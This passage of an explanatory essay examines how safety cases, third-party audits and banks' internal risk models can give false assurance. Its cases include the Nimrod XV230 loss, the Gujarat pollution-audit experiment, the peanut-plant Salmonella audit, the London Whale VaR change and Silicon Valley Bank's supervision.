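Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot pipe in a compartment at the bottom of the fuselage. The crew could not get to the fire, and the compartment had no automatic extinguisher. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers briefing on the accident, the pipe belonged to the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines so that the crew could restart one in flight. The manufacturers had made a fire more likely with each of three changes: they fitted the duct in about 1969, added a connected duct in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

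The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002, partly so that someone would look for old flaws like this one. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, had begun work on the Nimrod's safety case in 2001. BAE carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

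Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

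The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully either. It later went through the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004, part of the hot-air ducting had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The team completed the safety case four months later.

The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard as H73, though people often say the hazard was missed. Nobody assessed it properly. This failure was easier to prevent than the one at the food plant, where the hazard was missing from the plan. An official with no knowledge of aircraft could have asked for a list of open hazards and refused to sign until none remained. The project team could still have called H73 tolerable, but somebody would have had to defend that decision.

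### Assuming the conclusion

Haddon-Cave attributed the poor work to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those involved treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm what they already believed. The flying record was evidence of safety, but the fleet was ageing, had a history of fuel leaks, and was flying more intensively than before.

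The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, might have challenged the belief. According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), none of them helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases more widely because they were written to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of to find out what might make it unsafe, which turned them into self-fulfilling prophecies. Consultants who had never seen the aircraft wrote some of them and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

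*The Nimrod Review* nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and having the services write them themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. It also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety, but the ministry kept the old name. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created after the review, later found that too many safety cases were still "simply a repository" for evidence, with nothing connecting that evidence to the claim of safety.

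The Nimrod is strong evidence that a safety case can fail completely without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence against the offshore arrangement. The project team that managed the aircraft also signed off its safety case, so no independent regulator had to accept it. The ministry was also reorganising and making deep cuts, with a target of reducing costs by 20 percent in five years, and a prescriptive rule might have been neglected in the same way.

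### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who advised the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon, thinks the method itself is at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Asking for such an argument encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons why it is. Leveson argues that reviewers have the same bias, so a second reader may not correct it.

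Leveson (2014) added practical objections in *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion among safety engineers. A regulator who lets each firm choose its own form of argument needs experts who can judge every form. One European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex for officials to understand, so the officials relied on the firms' probability calculations. He could not explain how they would know whether the calculations were right. Norway had about 100 highly qualified staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson thought that American agencies could never hire enough people to oversee safety cases adequately.

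Leveson preferred rules that make engineers follow a specified process, and argued that this avoids confirmation bias because the firm does not choose what to tell the regulator. Her example was civil aviation, which had an excellent record without safety cases. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked in reply why the company engineers who certify airliners on the government's behalf did not suffer badly from the same bias.

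The 737 MAX crashes, four and five years later, suggest that they sometimes do. Boeing followed the established certification process but relied on an assumption about pilots that its own simulator test had contradicted. Someone always has to decide which assumptions to test and which evidence matters. Leveson is right that a specified process can force engineers to look for hazards, but they can still dismiss a result they don't like.

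Practitioners also pointed out that a list of required tasks can itself produce complacency, because an engineer can complete every task without asking whether the tasks are enough for an unusual design. A contributor to *The Next Accident Awaits* described a three-year railway project with 50 staff. The safety case recorded each hazard and the evidence that someone had dealt with it, and the contributor checked every entry at the end. This safety case seems to have been useful mainly as a record that remained available when staff changed, which is a more modest benefit than proof of safety.

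Academic supporters of the method concede much of Leveson's case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, consider confirmation bias a credible concern and describe the evidence for the method's value as poor. They argue that safety cases should be judged against the alternatives, which also lack good evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other published criticisms, including a lack of guidance on building a sound argument and the difficulty of expressing uncertainty.

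One remedy is to assign someone to argue that the system is unsafe. Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave quotes, observed that the method needs one person to build the argument and another to attack its assumptions, and that the second skill is too often missing. On the Nimrod, such a critic might have started from hazard H73, described how fuel could reach the duct, and required BAE to explain what would prevent that.

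QinetiQ already had a similar role, but it did not read the reports. A critic therefore needs enough time and expertise to find faults, and should not depend on the author's goodwill for future work. It would also help if the author had to answer each objection in writing and the regulator received both the objections and the replies. These measures are plausible, but Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether any version of the safety case improves safety, so nobody knows how much an appointed critic would add.

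### The peanut plant that passed its audit

An outside auditor could offer the independent criticism that a firm's own staff cannot, but whether the auditor does so depends partly on who hires them.

In March 2008, a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" for food safety. Within a year, health officials had traced a *Salmonella* outbreak to the company's peanut products. They confirmed more than 700 illnesses and linked the infection to nine deaths. No federal rule then required such a plant to have a HACCP plan. Large customers such as Kellogg asked for audits instead.

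Michael Moss and Andrew Martin of the *New York Times* described the audit in March 2009. The company paid for it and knew when the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to inspect a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He was an expert in fresh produce who did not know that peanuts were readily susceptible to *Salmonella*, and nobody had required him to test for it.

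Nestlé, another potential customer, sent its own inspectors to two of the company's plants, in 2002 and 2006, and decided not to buy from it. Nestlé's inspectors worked for a company that would suffer if the peanuts were contaminated, whereas the private auditor was paid by the company it inspected. This difference may have affected their findings, but the inspections took place years apart and Nestlé's staff may have been more skilled.

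Fraud also complicates the case. The company had shipped products after tests found *Salmonella* in them, and had falsified certificates for customers. In 2015 a federal court sentenced its former president, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison. An honest and competent auditor could have missed evidence that managers were hiding. But a dishonest firm benefits from an auditor who is easily deceived, and can pick one if it chooses its own auditor.

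### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment provides the best evidence of how much audits in general are distorted when the audited firm pays the auditor, which a single scandal cannot show.

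Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificates for false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

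But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Everyone the researchers spoke to, including the auditors, agreed that the reports were unreliable.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

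| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the audits matched the rechecks |

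The rechecks usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit, at the same point in the plant and with the same methods. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. The rechecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit at 73 percent of plants, but only 19 percent of the rechecked readings fell in that range. Auditors appear to have made up passing numbers that were not so low that they would attract attention. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

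The new rules reduced these false passes by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, while the rechecks found 14 percent there.

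About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules accounted for part of the estimated reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings.

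The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, apparently because they had most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits helped because the regulator was prepared to act on them, so they helped least at plants just over the limit, where it rarely did.

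Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but they did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people rechecking them.

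The experiment is very good evidence that auditors' independence depends on how they are assigned and paid and whether their work is rechecked, and that rules on qualifications and rotation are not enough. The lesson is harder to apply to management systems because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a company trains its staff adequately, whereas a chimney gas reading can be checked against a correct value. American offshore operators hire the outside auditors who review their safety programmes, and a second opinion on such a programme would be a much less decisive check than a second gas sample. The regulator could still recheck the factual parts of an audit, such as whether a drill took place or a repair was recorded.

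### Audits of the checking system

Even honest auditors can give false assurance. Michael Power, an accounting professor, explained how in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British public life. Auditors have too little time to examine all of an organisation's work, so they examine the system it uses to check itself. Power called this the "control of control". In a factory, the auditor looks at the inspection records and the procedure for keeping them, and may never look at the machine.

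Before an auditor can check an organisation, it has to produce something auditable, such as written procedures, logs and indicators. Power described two ways this can go wrong. The organisation may give the task to a separate office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else works as before, which is paper compliance. Or the audit may change the work too much, so that staff put their effort into whatever leaves a record and neglect what does not. When an audited organisation fails, people usually demand more auditing, although the failure might be a reason to doubt the audits.

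Witnesses gave Cullen almost the same account of safety cases at the later inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. They compared the railway with its accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military audits. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

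Power's theory fits these cases and the Canadian ministry that confirmed railways had safety management systems without finding out whether they worked. But it is an interpretation of how auditing spread and doesn't show how often audits fail. Examining the system is also sometimes sensible, because no inspector can watch every repair in an aircraft factory, and a good system controls thousands of repairs the inspector will never see. Gujarat's old audits were supposed to measure pollution directly and were still useless, so measuring the hazard doesn't help when the auditor has a reason to misreport it.

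### Telling a working system from a paper one

A complete set of documents is weak evidence of safety, because a firm that controls its hazards and one that complies only on paper can both produce it. An inspector learns more by choosing a hazard from the safety case and checking the equipment meant to control it. If the case relies on a valve closing within ten seconds, somebody should have tested that valve, and the inspector can ask to see it close. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to seek assurance that operators have identified every such requirement and can trace it to the plant. The inspector should choose the hazard without notice, since a firm can easily prepare one good example.

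The record of open hazards should also show why each one was closed. In a working system, entries close because someone has changed the equipment or procedure, and the record identifies the change. It is a bad sign if many close shortly before a deadline, or if they close because someone has reclassified the risk. H73 would have failed this test. The firm should also be able to name decisions that its analysis altered, such as a design it rejected or a job it delayed. If it can name none after years of risk assessment, either the analysis never gave managers a reason to change anything, which is very unlikely, or they are not using it.

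Inspectors can usually learn whether a procedure is followed in practice by interviewing workers, which costs little. Very few of the Nimrod's crews had heard of its safety case, and Boeing's production workers could not explain the company's safety management system. But a worker might follow a good procedure without knowing the official name of the system behind it, so an inspector should ask what the worker does when a part does not fit or an alarm sounds.

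Reports of faults are harder to interpret, because a rising number may mean either that the plant is deteriorating or that people have become more willing to report. A suspiciously regular pattern is more useful, as in Gujarat, where most particulate readings were just below the limit. The strongest evidence is agreement between the firm's own reports and unannounced checks by someone whose income does not depend on the result. Even this agreement can only confirm that the firm is controlling the hazards it has identified. To find the hazards it has missed, the regulator still needs somebody who understands the plant and is willing to argue that it is unsafe.

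## Banks that calculate their own capital requirements

Large banks estimate their own risks, and regulators use those estimates to decide how much capital each bank must have. Economists can later compare the estimates with loan defaults and trading results, so the evidence on how firms understate their own risks is better in banking than in aviation or offshore oil.

### What bank capital does

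A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses first. It is mainly shareholders' money, which the bank can lend out and does not have to repay. Suppose a bank has lent $100, using $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders take the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the bank is insolvent, because it owes depositors $92 and its remaining loans are worth only $90.

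Some loans go bad every year, and banks cover the average loss from interest and provisions. Capital absorbs the larger losses of unusually bad years. Bank managers usually want less capital than the public would, because other people bear part of the cost of a bank failure through deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on standards that governments write into their own laws. Its first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the share of an asset that counts towards this total. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 percent, so a $100 loan needed $8 of capital whether the company was strong or close to bankruptcy. This made lending to safe companies relatively expensive, and a bank could lend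 to riskier ones without needing more capital.

### How Basel II used the banks' own estimates

The committee's second accord, Basel II (2004), introduced the internal ratings-based approach, which let banks replace these fixed weights with a calculation based on their own estimates. In the simpler "foundation" version, the bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default. In the "advanced" version, it also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and how much of that the bank will lose. A supervisor has to approve the models first, which is a large task because many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*).

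Basel II requires a bank to have a sound process for estimating its risks, which is all a pure management duty would require, but it also puts the estimate into a formula that sets the bank's legal capital requirement. In the National Academies' grid, this requirement resembles a performance-based rule, except that the bank supplies the measurement. A pipeline operator that underestimates a threat may save the cost of a repair, but its estimate does not loosen a legal limit.

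### The formula

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula for a loan to a large company. It is easier to read in parts:

K = LGD × (D − PD) × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
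|---|---|---|
| K | Capital required, as a share of the amount owed | The formula |
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year, in average conditions | The bank |
| LGD | Loss given default, the share of the debt the bank would not recover in a downturn | The bank in the advanced version, the rules in the foundation version |
| M | Maturity of the loan in years | The loan's terms, or a standard 2.5 years |
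| D | Probability that the borrower defaults in a very bad year | The formula |
| R | Correlation, or how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy | The committee's formula, using the bank's PD |
| b | Adjustment for the greater risk of longer loans | The committee's formula, using the bank's PD |
| 0.999 | Confidence level, meaning that losses should exceed capital once in 1,000 years | The committee |
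| N and G | The standard normal distribution function, which turns a threshold into a probability, and its inverse | Mathematics |
| e and ln | The constant 2.718… and the natural logarithm | Mathematics |

The formula assumes a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold. G(PD) gives the threshold that matches PD, the bank's estimate of the probability of default in an average year. The term with 0.999 adds a severe downturn, and N converts the result back into a probability, D. The formula then subtracts PD because interest and provisions should cover average losses. To find the capital in dollars, the bank multiplies K by what the borrower is likely to owe at default.

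The committee wanted the capital for each loan to depend on that loan alone, which kept the calculation manageable. The formula therefore requires no extra capital when a bank has lent to 50 property developers in the same city, and supervisors have to deal with such concentrations separately. The committee chose the high confidence level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates. That margin gives some protection against honest mistakes, which should fall in both directions, but less protection if most errors reduce the requirement.

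### One loan at two estimates

Suppose a bank lends a large company $10 million for 2.5 years and expects to lose 45 percent of the debt if the company defaults. One analyst estimates the probability of default at 1 percent a year, and another estimates it at 0.5 percent.

| | PD of 1.00% | PD of 0.50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (R) | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default probability in a very bad year (D) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
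| Loss beyond the average, LGD × (D − PD) | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required (K) | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Capital on $10 million | $739,000 | $557,000 |

These results match the risk weights of 92.32 and 69.61 percent in the committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), multiplied by the 8 percent minimum.

The lower estimate cuts the capital requirement by about $182,000, or a quarter. On $10 billion of similar loans, it would free $182 million of capital, enough to support another $3.3 billion of lending at the lower requirement.

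A supervisor would find it hard to show that the lower estimate was wrong. Among 200 such borrowers, a 1 percent default rate means an average of two defaults a year, while a 0.5 percent rate means one. If the true rate is 1 percent and defaults are independent, the bank will see either one default or none in about 40 percent of years. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so several good years are weaker evidence for the lower estimate than they seem.

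### Value at risk and backtesting

Banks also use internal models for the securities and derivatives they trade. These models can estimate value at risk (VaR), a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a desk's one-day VaR at 99 percent confidence is $100 million, the desk can expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. VaR does not measure how much more the desk could lose on such a day.

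Under the rules in force during the 2008 crisis, a bank's capital for trading risk depended on its ten-day VaR multiplied by at least three. Regulators checked the bank's model by backtesting, or comparing its forecasts with actual results. A loss larger than the VaR counted as an exception, and an accurate 99 percent model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days. A bank with up to four was in the "green" zone. Five to nine put it in the "yellow" zone, where the multiplier began to rise, and ten or more put it in the "red" zone, where the multiplier was four.

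Backtesting should discourage banks from understating risk, but the penalty comes later than the benefit of lower capital requirements. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profit figures that included fees and commissions, which VaR is not supposed to cover. Steady fee income can hide a trading loss and make a poor model look accurate.

### German banks rated the same companies differently

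Behn and colleagues tested whether German banks biased their risk estimates after Basel II took effect in 2007. Banks moved their loan portfolios to the new approach in stages, as supervisors approved each model. A company might therefore borrow from two banks when only one had an approved model for that kind of loan. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default in the next year, but the estimate affected capital requirements only at the bank with the approved model.

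For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. At a typical probability of default, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Loan losses were no lower where the estimates were lower, and banks charged these borrowers similar or higher interest rates, which suggests that someone at the bank had a realistic idea of the risk. Supervisors were supposed to approve a model only once they trusted it, so the approved models should have been the more accurate ones.

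The researchers also calculated, more roughly, that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The comparison of loans to the same company is stronger evidence that banks deliberately lowered their estimates, because a bank can underestimate defaults unintentionally and the data include a recession.

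Behn and colleagues think that banks most likely used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements, though they accept that other interpretations are possible. The shortfall was greater at banks with less capital to spare and in the advanced version of the approach, where the bank had more discretion. Mistakes alone would not obviously produce that pattern. However, banks did not significantly reduce their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The estimates were worst for loans made after the reform, when the banks using models were also lending more, and new borrowers may have been harder to judge.

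### Trading losses beyond the forecast

Trading results allow a bank's risk model to be checked sooner than loans do. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002 to 2013. Their main sample had 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter. The average was 0.54 exceptions a quarter, while an accurate model should have produced 0.63.

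The rate changed greatly over time. Banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. At least by this test, they overstated their risk in calm years. A desire to save capital cannot explain that, so some of the errors probably came from models that adjusted poorly to changing markets.

The researchers found that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the average number. They allowed for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter. The relationship was stronger when the financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need reliable figures.

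A bank short of capital might also have a bad model. To separate deliberate understatement from bad modelling, the researchers compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks just over the line already faced much of the extra scrutiny, so they had less to lose from another exception. They had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This supports the charge of deliberate understatement but does not prove it, because a bank that has just had five exceptions may also have a worse model than one with four.

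### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase changed a value-at-risk (VaR) model in 2012, shortly before one of the best-known trading losses of the period. Its Chief Investment Office had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Bruno Iksil, a London employee, placed many of the trades, and other traders called him the "London Whale".

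In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit and caused the whole bank to exceed its limit too. Later that month the office adopted a new model, which reduced its VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The risk of the office's positions had not halved, and JPMorgan's own review found flaws in the model. Staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably made prices look half as volatile as they were.

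The office kept adding to its positions. GlobalCapital reported in *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* that JPMorgan had announced a loss of $2 billion. The total eventually reached $6.2 billion. The bank returned to its old model in May. Senate investigators found that the bank had told its federal regulator about the breached limits and the new model, and that the regulator had not followed up.

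The old model would have kept the office above its limit, so someone would have had to reduce the positions or openly approve an exception. It would not have predicted the $6.2 billion loss, which built up over months. The spreadsheet error may well have been accidental, but people who want a lower number have little reason to look for a mistake that produces one, and outsiders can rarely distinguish that failure to check from deliberate understatement.

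### The securities regulator's voluntary programme

From 2004 to 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a voluntary programme for the largest investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. No American agency had clear authority to supervise these groups as a whole, and European law required foreign groups to have such a supervisor. The banks agreed to SEC supervision, and in return the SEC let their brokerage businesses use internal models to calculate their capital.

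Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, and JPMorgan bought it with the government's help. The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had noticed Bear Stearns's concentration in mortgage securities, its high ratio of assets to capital and faults in its risk management, but had not pressed the bank to change. By September Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme that month, saying the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work".

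The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined four of the banks and found that three had been more highly leveraged in 1998 than in 2006, although critics often claim that the programme caused the banks' high leverage. Bear Stearns failed because lenders stopped renewing its short-term loans, even though it met its capital requirement until the end. The programme is better evidence that a regulator can record problems without acting on them than that internal models caused the collapse.

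### Other explanations of the 2008 crisis

Internal models of loan losses cannot explain why ordinary American banks failed in 2008, because those banks still used the fixed risk weights of Basel I. However, banks already used value-at-risk models for their trading, and European banks had begun using Basel II.

Weak capital rules explain more of the failure. Before the crisis, the international minimum for common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses most reliably, was effectively only 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. The rest of the 8 percent total capital requirement could be met with weaker forms of capital, such as some kinds of debt. A bank could therefore measure its risks honestly, obey the law and still have too little capital to survive a severe recession.

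Regulators also made some of the same mistakes as the banks. American regulators themselves set a risk weight of 20 percent for top-rated mortgage securities, so a bank needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 it held. They relied on private rating agencies to decide which securities qualified. The economist Viral Acharya, whom Behn and colleagues cite, argues that low weights made mortgage securities so attractive to banks that the securities became a danger to the whole system.

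The trading data contain signs of both shading, in which banks deliberately understate their risk, and shared error. Exceptions, the days when a bank's trading losses exceeded its model's estimate, rose across the industry in 2007, as one would expect if everyone had misjudged the market, but they rose more at banks that were short of capital. Shading probably made some banks weaker than they appeared, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause of the crisis. Removing the banks' models would also have left in place the regulators' mistaken risk weight for mortgage securities.

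### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, did not use internal models to set its capital requirement. But examiners also review how a bank manages its risks and tell it what to correct. This is the part of bank supervision closest to management-based regulation, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure is evidence of how well it works.

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology companies and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. It announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales and said it needed more capital. Because 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, customers rushed to withdraw them. Regulators closed the bank two days after the announcement.

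Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, noted in *Modernizing financial regulation* that dozens of supervisory findings were outstanding at the time. In its 2023 review, the Fed blamed the bank's management and also faulted supervisors for being too slow to identify problems and act on them, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026). The 2023 review also described something similar to JPMorgan's model change. When the bank's model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held.

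Bowman commissioned a second review from Starling, a consulting firm, and announced its initial findings in September 2026. The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed (Liezel Once, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, 2026). Examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

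The reviews give different reasons why supervisors had become so cautious. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman* reports that the 2023 review, led by Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, partly blamed looser rules adopted in 2019 and a change in attitude under an earlier vice chair, Randal Quarles. Starling rejected both explanations. Neither review was well placed to settle the question. Bowman had complained that other board members had no chance to contribute to the 2023 report (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Fed has not released Starling's full report, which Senator Elizabeth Warren called an attempt to rewrite history. Starling's preliminary findings mainly reassess three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

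The reviews agree that supervisors did not force the bank to fix its problems in time. The Fed already had a written record of warnings, as the FAA did with Boeing's removal procedure. Examination teams must now report monthly on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, which should make it harder to leave a decision to somebody else. Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 percent.

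In June 2026 Bowman told Congress that supervisors should focus on material financial risks rather than process deficiencies, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight*. That would help if trivial findings had distracted examiners from important ones. But at Silicon Valley Bank, poor management of interest-rate risk was a process deficiency before it led to a loss, so process deficiencies and material risks are hard to separate in advance.

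### Crude limits behind the models

After 2008, the Basel Committee kept internal models but added limits that depend less on them. The leverage ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its total exposures, without adjusting for risk, and the international minimum is 3 percent. The output floor limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using models. Its risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of what they would be under the standard weights.

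The floor would add little to the capital required for the loan in the earlier example. If a bank had only loans like that one, each with a standard weight of 100 percent, the floor would raise its capital from $557,000 to $580,000 per $10 million. The bank would keep most of its saving from the lower estimate. The floor matters more for loans with very low estimates, where the model's weight is furthest below the standard weight.

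Critics usually object that crude limits reward banks for taking more risk. The table applies the Basel II formula to three $10 million loans with the same terms as before. Regulators apply the leverage ratio to the whole bank, so the figures describe banks that make only one kind of loan.

| Probability of default | Capital under the formula | Capital under a 3% leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $157,000 | $300,000 |
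| 0.50% | $557,000 | $300,000 |
| 5.00% | $1,199,000 | $300,000 |

If the leverage ratio were the only rule, all three loans would need the same capital, and the bank would have a reason to choose the riskiest because it pays the most interest. When both rules apply, the bank must meet whichever requirement is higher, which removes most but not all of this incentive. A bank with only the safest loans could still switch to borrowers with three times the probability of default (0.15 percent) before the formula required more than $300,000 in capital.

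Behn and colleagues conclude in a policy brief that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Their study is good evidence that banks exploit complicated rules, but it does not test whether simple ones work better, and they acknowledge that the old flat charges distorted lending. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements before it failed. Its bonds carried little risk of default, so the standard risk weights did not reflect the danger from rising interest rates. Crude limits are easiest to justify as a backstop, because a bank cannot reduce its leverage requirement by changing its estimate of how risky a loan is.

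### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The Basel Committee's international standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements, also restricts what banks may estimate. Banks must use a probability of default of at least 0.05 percent for most loans, and they cannot use the advanced version for certain borrowers. The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030.

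The United States already had a stricter floor. Under a law passed in 2010, its largest banks must calculate their requirement with both their own models and the standard method and meet the higher result, so the models can only raise the legal minimum above the standard figure. The dispute has been about how high the requirements should be. A 2023 proposal would have raised them by an estimated 16 percent for the affected banks, and a 2024 version by 9 percent for the very largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

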